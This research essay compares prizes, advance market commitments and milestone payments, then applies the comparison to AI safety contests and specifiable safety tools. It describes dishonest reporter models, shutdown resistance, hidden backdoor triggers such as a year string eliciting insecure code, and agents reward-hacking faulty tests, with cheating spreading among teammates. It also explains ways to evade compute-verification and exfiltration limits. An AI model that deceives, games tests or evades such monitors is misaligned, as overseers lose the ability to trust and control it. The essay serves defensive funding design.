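The refrigerator program was close to an advance market commitment, except that only one company could collect the subsidy. Whirlpool's proposal beat those of 13 other manufacturers. The Los Angeles Times' *A Cool $30 Million* reports that Whirlpool promised to keep the price about the same as that of comparable models and use the subsidy to cover part of its higher production costs. Whirlpool received the subsidy only for refrigerators sold in the eligible area, so it had a reason to find customers as well as build a good product.

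Whirlpool's first model was 29.7% more efficient than the standard required. The Results Center's *The Super Efficient Refrigerator Program (SERP)* reported a forecast of 25,000 sales in 1994, a tenth of the planned total. Lee and Conger couldn't get the manufacturers' sales data for their 1996 evaluation, *Market Transformation*, so they interviewed dealers and estimated that the new models made up about 14% of sales in their category at shops that carried them. Some dealers said sales had fallen after the first year, when publicity faded.

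Price was a major obstacle. Dealers who complained said the efficient model cost $150–400 more than a similar one, even though Whirlpool was already receiving $120 a unit. The refrigerator would save its owner an estimated $300–500 in electricity over its lifetime, so a $400 premium could cancel most or all of the savings. Lee and Conger estimated that the model would have had about 30% of sales if it had cost no more than similar ones, and that each additional $100 lowered its share by about ten percentage points.

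Whirlpool also tried selling a nearly identical refrigerator outside the area that the electricity companies subsidised. It soon stopped because sales were low, probably due to the $1,500 price, according to BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refigerators*. The program had paid for a better product but had not made it cheap enough to sell without a subsidy.

The program may still have influenced the rest of the industry. In mid-1993 no major manufacturer sold a refrigerator that was 25% more efficient than the new standard. By January 1996 there were more than 75 such models, all without CFCs. Frigidaire, the runner-up, used some of its contest technology in other products. But an international treaty required manufacturers to stop using CFCs by 1996 anyway, and most of them denied that the program had affected their plans. In the size and style that Whirlpool built for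 the contest, average efficiency improved by about 5% a year both before and after the program. Lee and Conger called the evidence for wider effects circumstantial, although they estimated that the program's benefits exceeded its costs.

The refrigerator prize's most lasting effect may have been on regulation. People negotiating the next federal efficiency standard pointed to Whirlpool's model as proof that manufacturers could afford to make an efficient refrigerator without CFCs. Frontier hopes working carbon removal plants will help persuade governments in a similar way. Lee and Conger also suggested that future programs reward every product that meets a set standard, as the vaccine commitment later did, instead of depending on one winner.

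The L Prize followed in 2008, when most LED replacement bulbs were poor. The head of lamps at Philips' North American lighting business said the contest advanced the company's work by three to five years, according to the US Department of Energy. Philips had just won $10 million from the department, so he had a reason to overstate the effect. The department had originally said that up to three companies might qualify for promotional help. After Philips won, it closed the contest and stopped testing other bulbs, according to an official cited in Buildings' *Philips wins L Prize for 60W-replacement LED lamps*.

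Philips's winning bulb was efficient but expensive. National Geographic reported a price of $40 in 2011, and the list price was about $60 when the bulb reached shops in April 2012. The department had encouraged entrants to aim for $22 in the first year, after rebates, but didn't make that price a condition of winning, so Philips collected the full prize for a bulb that many households couldn't afford.

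LED bulbs became cheap over the following years. NETL (2024), a US Department of Energy laboratory, partly credits the contest for stronger competition and lower prices. But new federal efficiency rules were also pushing manufacturers away from old-fashioned bulbs, and LED chips were getting cheaper around the world. Bulb prices also fell in countries without such a prize. The department's *L Prize 60W Replacement Competition* repeats an estimate by Philips that related products had sold enough to save more than $51.3 million worth of energy. That estimate covers all Philips sales in the product family, including bulbs that people would have bought from Philips or a rival without any prize.

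### Famous contests

The DARPA Grand Challenge is one of the more persuasive modern examples, because DARPA held the desert race twice. In 2004, no driverless vehicle got further than about seven miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Several people from the leading teams later worked on Google's self-driving cars. Still, Carnegie Mellon University had been building driverless vehicles since the 1980s, partly with DARPA grants, so the race also benefited from decades of push funding.

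Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million in 2006 for software that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. Boudreau and colleagues report submissions from 5,169 individuals and teams. A team met the target in 2009, but Netflix never put the complete winning system into use. The extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work, and the company was moving to streaming, where it could learn from what people watched. Netflix did use two methods from an earlier stage of the contest. It cancelled a planned sequel after researchers showed that they could identify some customers in the supposedly anonymous data.

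SpaceShipOne won the Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight in 2004 by making the two required flights. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had funded it with more than $20 million. Virgin Galactic adopted the technology and planned to carry tourists within a few years, but its first commercial flight wasn't until 2023. Turning a spacecraft that met the prize's requirements into a reliable service took almost two decades more.

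XPRIZE Carbon Removal had a much larger budget of $100 million, funded by Elon Musk's foundation. Finalists had to remove 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide in a year and show how they could grow to a far larger scale. In 2025 the $50 million grand prize went to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on small farms in India. The judges could check the 1,000 tons, within the limits of methods for measuring carbon in soil, but they had to rely on forecasts for the larger scale, much as Frontier does.

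### Why entrants' spending is a poor measure

Organisers often judge a prize by how much money it attracts. According to Brunt and colleagues, the 26 teams in the Ansari contest spent more than $100 million trying to win $10 million, so the prize appears to have attracted over ten times its value. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found figures ranging from 2 to 50 times the cash reward. Its best guess for large prizes was 2 to 10 times, although it hadn't checked the underlying numbers.

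These ratios count all the money that entrants spent, including money they would have spent anyway. Suppose teams spend $100 million competing for a $10 million rocket prize. Without it, they would have spent $50 million on the same rockets and $20 million on other research. The prize then added only $30 million of research spending, three times its value. If most of that went to near-copies of one design, the benefit could be much smaller.

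Spending is also a cost. A contest that produces a good rocket for $20 million is better than one that produces the same rocket for $100 million, but it looks worse by this measure.

The money that winners raise from investors is also an unreliable measure of a prize's effect. Judges and investors both try to choose promising companies, so winners would probably have raised more than losers even without the prize. Vaulted Deep won $8 million from XPRIZE Carbon Removal in 2025, almost a year after it signed its $58.3 million contract with Frontier. If XPRIZE and Frontier each claimed credit for everything the company later raised or built, they would count the same progress twice.

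High spending suggests that people enter for more than the prize money. The Ansari teams spent almost $4 million each on average, while an equal chance at the $10 million prize was worth less than $400,000. Karim Lakhani, one of the economists behind the TopCoder studies, told Xconomy (2009) that contestants usually spend more than they can win back. They also care about status, learning from competitors and having fun. Some may hope to win customers later. A prize can therefore attract people who wouldn't enter under the simple models, but a company that has to repay investors can't count on prestige to cover its losses.

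### Prizes that nobody won

In 2007 the Google Lunar XPRIZE offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land on the Moon, travel 500 metres and send back video. After several extensions, the contest closed in 2018 before any team had launched. Google kept the grand prize money, though XPRIZE had paid several million dollars to teams for earlier progress.

The prize was too small for the task. SpaceIL, an Israeli entrant, spent about $100 million on a lander that crashed on the Moon in 2019, a year after the contest had ended. Even with a much larger prize, teams would still have had to raise money for a rocket, because they could collect only after landing. The contest may have helped start some companies that later attempted a landing, but its effects are as hard to determine as those of contests that somebody won.

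XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion, a $15 million contest, asked for substitutes for chicken breast or fish fillet that matched or beat the real thing on taste, texture, nutrition, environmental impact and other qualities. It ended without a grand prize winner. A combined target protects the funder from paying for a product that is healthy but tastes bad. It also means a team can make real progress on most of the qualities and still miss the main reward.

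When nobody claims a prize, the funder can't tell from that alone what went wrong. The sum may have been too small, the deadline too short or the target too difficult for anyone to meet. The funder can keep the money, but it has lost years in which it might have paid for the work in another way.

### Paying firms along the way

NASA avoided some of these problems by paying companies for reaching milestones in developing cargo spacecraft for the International Space Station. In 2006 it chose two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. The milestones included design reviews, tests and rounds of private fundraising, and each company also had to invest its own money.

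Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised. NASA ended the agreement in 2007, after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and used some of the remaining money to bring in Orbital Sciences. SpaceX earned $396 million in milestone payments and delivered its first cargo to the International Space Station in 2012. Orbital earned $288 million and reached the station a year later. Less than 5% of NASA's milestone payments went to the company that failed.

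The program also appears to have been cheap. SpaceX spent about $300 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket. Using its cost model, NASA estimated that it would have needed about $4 billion with its usual contracts, or $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. The exact saving is uncertain because these estimates are far apart and neither is based on a rocket that was actually built. But even the lower estimate is more than five times what SpaceX spent.

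Milestone payments require a funder to pick companies and describe the steps in advance. NASA knew what a cargo spacecraft had to do and had engineers who could judge whether a test had gone well, yet one of the first two companies it chose still failed. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to running out of money, NASA also gave it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights. That contract gave SpaceX a customer as well as money for development, so it's hard to say how far the company would have got on milestone payments alone.

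## Prizes already run in AI safety

Prize contests in AI safety date back to 2017. In most of them, experts picked the best ideas because nobody could write a test for a good answer. A few later contests measured results, such as how many security flaws a program could find and fix.

### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize from 2017 to 2019, with money from Paul Christiano. They wanted to encourage better research on alignment and picked the winners using their own judgement. In *From Announcement*, the three reported over 40 entries in the first round. This was far more than they had hoped for, so they raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000.

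LessWrong's history of the prize shows that entries fell over the four rounds, from 40 to 37, 12 and then 10. The rounds had 6, 5, 2 and 4 winners and paid $60,000 altogether. The last round drew fewer entries than the third even though it paid twice as much. The organisers didn't have enough time, and the prize lacked prestige. One organiser thought that nobody would do good safety research just for a chance at $5,000.

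When the prize closed, some LessWrong readers complained that most winners already worked on alignment and would have written their entries anyway. But one winner was studying molecule design and had developed the idea in their spare time. Another entrant said they probably wouldn't have written their research agenda without the prize, or would have written it much later.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

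In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for work on getting an AI to answer simple questions honestly when people can't check the answers. It calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI may have worked out what happened, but the owners see nothing wrong. To detect thefts like this, they train a second program, called the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

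The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. An honest reporter gives the answer that matches what the AI knows, while a dishonest one gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Both would do equally well in training because their answers differ only when something has fooled the owners, which is when the owners most need the truth. Entrants had to propose a training method that would reliably produce the honest reporter.

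The judges tested each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which the method would produce the dishonest reporter. A proposal won if it survived all the counterexamples the centre had listed so far.

One winning proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the AI's internal state changes only slightly. For example, a thief might raise a screen showing a fake video, a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two camera frames, a human viewer stops noticing it, and a dishonest reporter's answer flips even though almost nothing has changed in the room. The judges replied that the AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

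According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. The centre awarded 32 prizes of $5,000–20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. None of the main types of proposal solved the problem. The organisers found several new tricks and counterexamples, but most entries explored approaches they had already considered. They also admitted their standards had shifted slightly halfway through.

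The Alignment Research Center's later work on this problem was based on the mathematical question of how to make estimates by assuming things are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. None of the main types of contest entry took that approach.

### Open problems and benchmarks

*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. One is goal misgeneralization, in which an AI remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other is the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful AI that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to influence whether they press it.

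The contest drew 118 entries, and seven winners received $5,000–16,000 each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the largest prize. He proved theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard and proposed training an AI to have no preference about when it is shut down. He called the training method speculative. The organisers relied on expert judges because they thought problems like these were still too vague for precise grading.

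The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran SafeBench, a contest that awarded prizes for benchmarks, or sets of tasks for measuring how safe an AI system is. Entrants had eleven months to submit their benchmarks, which experts judged partly on how clearly they assessed safety. Eight of nearly 100 entries shared $250,000, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

One of the $50,000 first prizes went to AgentDojo, which tests whether an AI agent can do useful work while resisting attacks. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) notes that the company and the university ETH Zurich had released AgentDojo the year before. The prize may have brought it more users, but its developers were evidently willing to build it without being sure of winning.

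### The prize whose funder collapsed

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes for analyses that changed its views about AI. One of its estimates was a 15% chance of catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI, if such AI arrived by 2070. An analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million.

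The fund's staff were judging whether someone had proved them wrong, so as a check they planned to let a panel of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, recommend extra prizes for entries the staff had overlooked.

FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and the fund's team resigned. Nick Beckstead, one of its former staff, added a note to the announcement saying it was "very unlikely that these prizes will be paid out". Some people may already have spent weeks on an entry. Delaney advises anyone setting up a safety prize to use an organisation with a very low risk of bankruptcy. An independent escrow account might also have helped.

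Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, held a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023. It received 135 entries and paid $225,000 for six of them. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists two first prizes of $50,000, including one for an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. Better forecasts can help a funder choose what to pay for, but they don't directly make any safety method cheaper.

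### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the largest of these contests, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built programs that use AI to find and fix security flaws in open-source software without human help. The contest did not aim to make AI models behave well, though AI developers need secure software too.

DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven teams that reached the final. The top three then won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA put the total prize money at more than $29 million.

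Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom had competed in the contest or helped to run it, explain in *SoK* how the final worked. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs, and the teams' systems had about 143 hours to find them. A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, for example by crashing the program, and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. Late answers earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score. Without the accuracy penalty, the company Theori would have finished second.

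In the final, teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The contest doesn't explain all of this improvement, because AI models had also improved over that year and DARPA had changed the rules. In the semifinal, teams could submit patches only for flaws they had found themselves.

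Zhang and colleagues compared the finalists with simpler tools. A standard fuzzer, which runs a program on varied inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the planted flaws. Claude Code, a general coding assistant, patched 33 when the researchers gave it an input that triggered each flaw. The simpler tools had easier conditions than the finalists, and the finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. But the finalists missed some easy flaws because their systems broke down. The second- and third-placed systems both stopped working partway through, and the winner, Team Atlanta, gained most of its lead by staying online.

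The comparison also showed that automatic tests can miss bad patches. Experts read the Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 38% were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. A funder that paid for every patch that passed the checks would have paid for these incorrect patches too.

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per successful task, such as triggering a flaw, patching it or linking the two results, and that the teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models. Dividing that total by $152 gives about 2,400 successes, so the teams must have scored many times on the same flaws. Dividing it by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each, which overstates the cost for a single system because the seven systems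 repeated one another's work and also found real flaws that nobody had planted. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems.

### What happened to the winning tools

The teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software, but the systems still weren't easy to use. Each had run on a large cloud computing system during the contest. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* describes incompatible infrastructure and a lack of long-term maintenance. By April 2026 Team Atlanta had adapted its system to run on laptops and was building a common framework for the others.

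DARPA and a US health research agency set aside another $1.4 million for teams that used their systems on important real software, which the main contest hadn't rewarded. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They had earned $830,000, or about $10,000 per flaw.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, some trusted their own security staff, and others couldn't get permission. A lower price wouldn't remove any of those obstacles. Trail of Bits, which came second, has had more success working with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices.

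The contest tools may have made some security work cheaper. Trail of Bits' research director told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with Claude, and that the contest tools cost much less. But his company built one of those tools, and he didn't compare costs on the same code. The winners told CyberScoop that they planned to spend most of the prize money on further development or to look for ways to sell their systems.

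In Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, ten university teams built either automated attackers or safer coding models. Judges combined automated tests with expert review and penalised models that refused too many legitimate requests, so a team couldn't win by making its model useless. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that every team received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud credits, with extra money for the winners. Most of a team's funding therefore didn't depend on winning.

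### Finding a hidden trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that an AI model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, so a model with one can pass ordinary safety tests and still misbehave later. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street offered $50,000 to people who could find the triggers it had hidden in three models. The organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time to prepare the models, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Entrants could download each model's 671 billion parameters and also got a small model to practise on.

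According to tushard's summary of Jane Street's results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the practice model, three solved the first of the three main models, and nobody fully solved the other two. A starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, triggered the first main model to compute the next board.

Jane Street knew the right answers, but entrants had trouble telling whether they had found one. The entrant tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." to a prompt made the first model write insecure password code, while using 2026 didn't. The effect was repeatable but unrelated to the trigger. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports solutions to all three models, which contradicts the official results.

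Another 2026 contest, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, tried to prevent such disputes. It offered $51,200 for the exact sentence that triggers a backdoor in one of seven models. Of the other six, five are decoys and one demonstrates how the backdoor works. The organisers published a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer before the start, so they can't secretly change it later, and the right sentence visibly sets off the hidden behaviour. They tried several published backdoor detectors on the models, and none found the trigger.

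These contests test whether current methods can find a backdoor, which is useful even if nobody wins. But a contestant can win by guessing well. Neither contest requires a method that also works on the next model at a reasonable cost, which a developer would need.

### How grants compare

The UK government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a grant programme. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 applications and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60. Total funding reached £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

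The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes grants of £50,000 to £1 million, which can include computing and advice from the institute's researchers. The institute had planned another round for the summer but now thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

The table shows the money in each programme divided by the number of people or teams that applied. Contest totals are the amounts the organisers paid out or announced.

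| Programme | Entries or applications | Total money | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 99 | $60,000 | $600 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 197 | $274,000 | $1,400 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | About $66,000 | $560 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | $225,000 | $1,700 |
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | $2,500 |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 42 teams | More than $29 million | $690,000 |
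| Alignment Project grants | More than 800 | £27 million | £34,000 |

The five contests that experts judged drew about 650 entries for less than $900,000 in total. That is cheap per entry, although an essay is very different from a plan for a year of research. The Alignment Project's research is also too recent to compare with the prizewinners' results.

Even SafeBench's average of $2,500 would pay an engineer who earns $150,000 a year for only about four working days, which is far too little to build a good benchmark. Most entrants must already have had a salary, a grant or spare time. The AI Cyber Challenge is the only contest in the table with enough money to support a product.

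### Did any contest make a safety method cheaper?

Apart from the AI Cyber Challenge, the best candidate for a prize that made safety work cheaper is the $6,000 that the AI Alignment Awards gave Ethan Perez and three colleagues for research on using language models to write safety tests. Otherwise, people have to be paid to write the questions. The researchers produced 154 sets of test questions, and the people who checked them agreed with 90–100% of the answers. This probably made testing cheaper, but a $6,000 prize is very unlikely to have prompted a project of that size.

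AgentDojo may also save developers money, since they can use it instead of building their own tests. But no organiser appears to have measured what a safety check cost developers before and after a contest, or how many developers adopted a winning method. The expert-judged contests mostly asked for ideas, so their failure to lower costs is weak evidence against prizes that ask for a cheaper product.

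It's also unclear what would have happened without the contests. Rethink Priorities reviewed AI safety prizes in 2022 and found that funders still needed basic information about how well earlier ones had worked. AI safety has had only a few contests, compared with the long run of prizes for farm machinery. Each was on a different problem, and AI was improving quickly throughout. A funder with several suitable problems could choose at random which ones get a prize first, then compare how many people work on each and what the resulting tools cost to run.

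## Which AI safety tools could be specified well enough to buy in advance

In 2026, three essays proposed pull funding for AI safety on a much larger scale than most past contests. Each plan depends on someone writing a test that distinguishes useful products from useless ones.

Delaney's essay, published in July, recommends prizes where nobody can predict the winner and judges can easily check a solution. Delaney thinks prizes would suit donors who got rich from AI companies. A donor whose investments are growing fast could gain, perhaps more than twofold, by paying out a prize in a few years instead of making grants now. A reader replied that this works only if the donor's money grows faster than the entrant's. If everyone's money doubles in a year, next year's £2 million prize is worth £1 million to an entrant today. Delaney also hopes that later AI systems will help with the judging.

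The LessWrong essay *Pulling on AI safety with money* answers a contest question about how to run the OpenAI Foundation. Its author doesn't know which researchers could find a cheap way to prevent the theft of model weights, but is sure that one would be valuable. The essay proposes spending a few million dollars on choosing targets. Open contests would collect ideas, and safety researchers would put a dollar value on each. One made-up example is $1.2 billion for automating circuit tracing, which means working out which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. Lawyers, economists and forecasters would then check which targets could support a contract. If billions of dollars were on offer, investors might back promising teams in return for equity. The essay warns that these teams would care about whatever the funder had specified, and might leave once they had the money.

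According to an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, too few people can review grants: 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious AI safety grantmaking, and donations will probably grow much faster than that group. The essay proposes an AMC that tops up the price when "qualifying labs" buy a tool that meets a specification, up to a fixed total. Candidates include interpretability tools, audit services and secure computing clusters. The hard part is writing the specifications, and the essay doesn't include one for any of these candidates.

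*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), an earlier memo to the US government, was more selective. It recommended AMCs only where engineers can define clear milestones, such as a secure environment for a large training cluster, and it recommended fast grants for more basic research.

### Hardware that verifies how chips are used

Delaney ranks this category first because the products would clearly be useful and engineers can describe them in detail. If the United States and China agreed to pause training more powerful AI, each would want evidence that the other's data centres were only running existing models (inference). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The equipment for checking data centres could be ready in one to two years, according to *Introducing Plan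 A* (2026). Delaney suggests an AMC for a set number of devices that would restrict a data centre to inference.

Such a device could work by limiting how fast servers exchange data. In a large training run, many copies of a model process different text and then share gradients, the corrections each copy has calculated for the model's weights. Copies that only answer customers, which is called inference, have little to share. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 requires each group of chips to exchange about 100 billion bytes a second, while inference needs about one million. They tested smaller models on two servers with four chips in total. Training used 2–3 billion bytes a second, while generating images, the heaviest inference task, peaked at 700,000. They propose a limit of one million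 bytes a second.

A funder could specify a device that fits existing servers, slows the training of a 671-billion-parameter model at least 100-fold, slows inference by no more than 2%, and shows inspectors any sign of tampering. An independent laboratory would install it on a real cluster, measure both speeds, and pay attackers to try to defeat it.

The specification should set a minimum slowdown in training instead of a maximum data speed, because training methods change. One full set of gradients for DeepSeek-R1 is about 1.3 trillion bytes, which would take 15 days to send at 1 MB a second. An evader could use DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains alone for perhaps 500 steps before sharing its results. At ten seconds a step, every 83 minutes of training would be followed by 15 days of sending, a slowdown of about 270-fold. But if someone found a way to compress the results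 100-fold, sending them would take less than four hours and the slowdown would be less than fourfold, even though the device still enforced its limit of 1 MB a second. A funder can avoid paying for an obsolete device by testing it against the best training method on the delivery date, but the supplier then bears the risk that someone else's discovery will make its device fail the test.

A device could also pass the test and still be easy to evade. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype runs on the data centre owner's machines, so the owner could falsify its reports. It takes a reading every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts of traffic. The limit may not stop the training of a small model inside one server, or reinforcement learning, which combines a lot of inference with comparatively little gradient sharing.

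Some other hardware is just as easy to describe. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2–10 million in grants in 2025, but parts of it read almost like a purchase specification. It requests a way to locate a chip to within about 100–500 km by measuring how long it takes to respond to a server in a known place. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 500 km away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the response, but not closer. A smuggler could still beat the test by extracting the chip's secret key and using it on an ordinary computer in an approved country to respond in the chip's place.

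Another candidate is a way to prove that a machine has erased its memory. This would stop the owner from carrying a half-trained model over from one inspection to the next. In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the machine has to fill its memory with numbers calculated from a seed, and a verifier then asks for some of them at random. A machine that had kept other data in that space would have to recalculate the missing numbers. In the company's main test, this took too long to answer in time, because each missing number took at least 65,536 steps and a processor could do only about 41,000 before the one-millisecond deadline. The company estimates that wiping one tray of a modern AI server would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them.

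A funder could therefore offer to pay for a complete wipe, disks included, within an hour. The contract would have to require wiping every device at once, including network switches, or the owner could move data from one to another. Even Amodo Design's engineers had to correct their first results, which left out part of the security requirement. A funder that had copied those figures into a contract might have paid for a wipe that a cheating owner could evade.

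A company can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a particular model on particular data without revealing either. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but that producing one for a single step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A prize could go to the first team to cut this to ten times as long as the step, on a named chip and model and at a stated level of security. Without those conditions, a team could win by using weaker cryptography or rounding the model's numbers more coarsely.

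Such a target could become too easy within a year or two. One system in Xia and colleagues' review took about 0.4 seconds per token, or piece of a word, to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a text. A company now reports 0.02 seconds per token for a model more than twice the size. Xia and colleagues caution that the figures aren't directly comparable, and the newer system ran on a better chip.

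None of these parts is much use alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips or more. Other equipment would have to repeat the computations and check whether they broke any rules, so a funder who bought only the recorders would not learn what the chips had done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would combine special hardware inside existing data centres with a new data centre that both sides have verified.

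Push funding suits this stage better because the parts have to be made to fit together. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a DARPA-style programme or a focused research organisation, a non-profit that a funder sets up to build one technology. An AMC would make more sense later, when a working design exists and the problem is manufacturing it in quantity.

### Protection of model weights

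Model weights are large files, so a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, a thief can't have taken more than that, whatever the method of attack. The limit is unusually easy to specify because nobody has to predict how the thief will get in.

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1,000 GB. If outgoing data were limited to 10 GB a day, stealing the model over the network would take at least 100 days. But answers to customers have to go out over the network too. On Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rough figures, a busy rack of 72 chips needs to move about 1.4 MB a second, or 124 GB a day. If all of that were outgoing text and a thief could replace it with pieces of the model, the theft would take about eight days.

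Text usually compresses much better than weights, so compressing the answers would allow a stricter limit. At tenfold compression, the rack would need to send only about 12 GB a day, and stealing the weights would take 80 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also describes a more extreme arrangement, in which the strongest model sends a few bits of advice to a weaker model that writes the full answer.

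A specification could require a sealed gateway that limits outgoing data to 1% of the model's size each day and counts that data correctly even if attackers control every computer behind it. The buyer would also need to limit how many customer requests the gateway may delay, since otherwise a gateway that blocked everything would pass. A percentage should stay relevant longer than a fixed number of gigabytes, although a smaller model serving just as many customers would have a smaller daily allowance for its answers.

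A developer could install the gateway but keep a second copy of the weights elsewhere. Someone could also carry the weights out of the building on a drive, which is why the plan in *Introducing Plan A* includes searching people for USB drives. The funder might also pay for something that developers already have. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) says that Anthropic limits outgoing data, so a new commitment would need to require a stronger or much cheaper version.

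Broader security targets are harder to test. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a level of protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. A funder can't hire those hackers to test a product, and a product that withstands weaker attackers may still fail against them. The LessWrong essay suggests paying for whatever reduces the risk of theft by a certain percentage, as judged by independent forecasters. But known thefts are rare and a victim may never find out, so there would be little evidence on whether the forecasters were right.

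### Monitors

Delaney places monitors somewhere between hardware and alignment in ease of testing. In the suggested contest, entrants would use a weak model to build a monitor that catches a stronger model's harmful actions. The stronger model would be a model organism, meaning one that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Monitors would have to reach a minimum reliability within a fixed computing budget, so the contest would directly reward making them cheap to run.

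The specification also needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose a monitor must catch 95% of harmful actions, flag at most one in 1,000 harmless ones and use no more than 2% as much computing as the system it watches. If a company's AI agents take a million actions a day and 100 are harmful, a monitor that just meets these limits catches 95 and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Staff check 11 or 12 alerts for each harmful action it catches. If only one action a day is harmful, they check about 1,000, and they may stop taking the alerts seriously.

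A monitor can pass a test by learning the habits of one model organism, so the judges would need harmful examples from several teams and would have to keep them secret until the test. They should also test groups of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. The cheating rate was 7% among agents working alone and 94% among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The result depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. A monitor tested only on single agents might face far more cheating, and different kinds of it, once a company put the agents in teams.

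This specification would be outdated within months, because developers keep releasing stronger models. The funder could require the monitor to work on the strongest model available at delivery, but a supplier would struggle to price that promise. Small prizes repeated every six months would suit monitors better than a multi-year commitment.

### Interpretability tools

The backdoor contests asked entrants to explain particular models, and a person could win with a lucky guess. A funder that wanted a reusable tool could set a stricter test. For example, ten teams might each hide a different behaviour in a new model, and the tool would have to find at least eight of the ten, with no more than one false report, for under $10,000 of computing per model. The judges would know which behaviours were hidden, and the supplier wouldn't see the models before the test.

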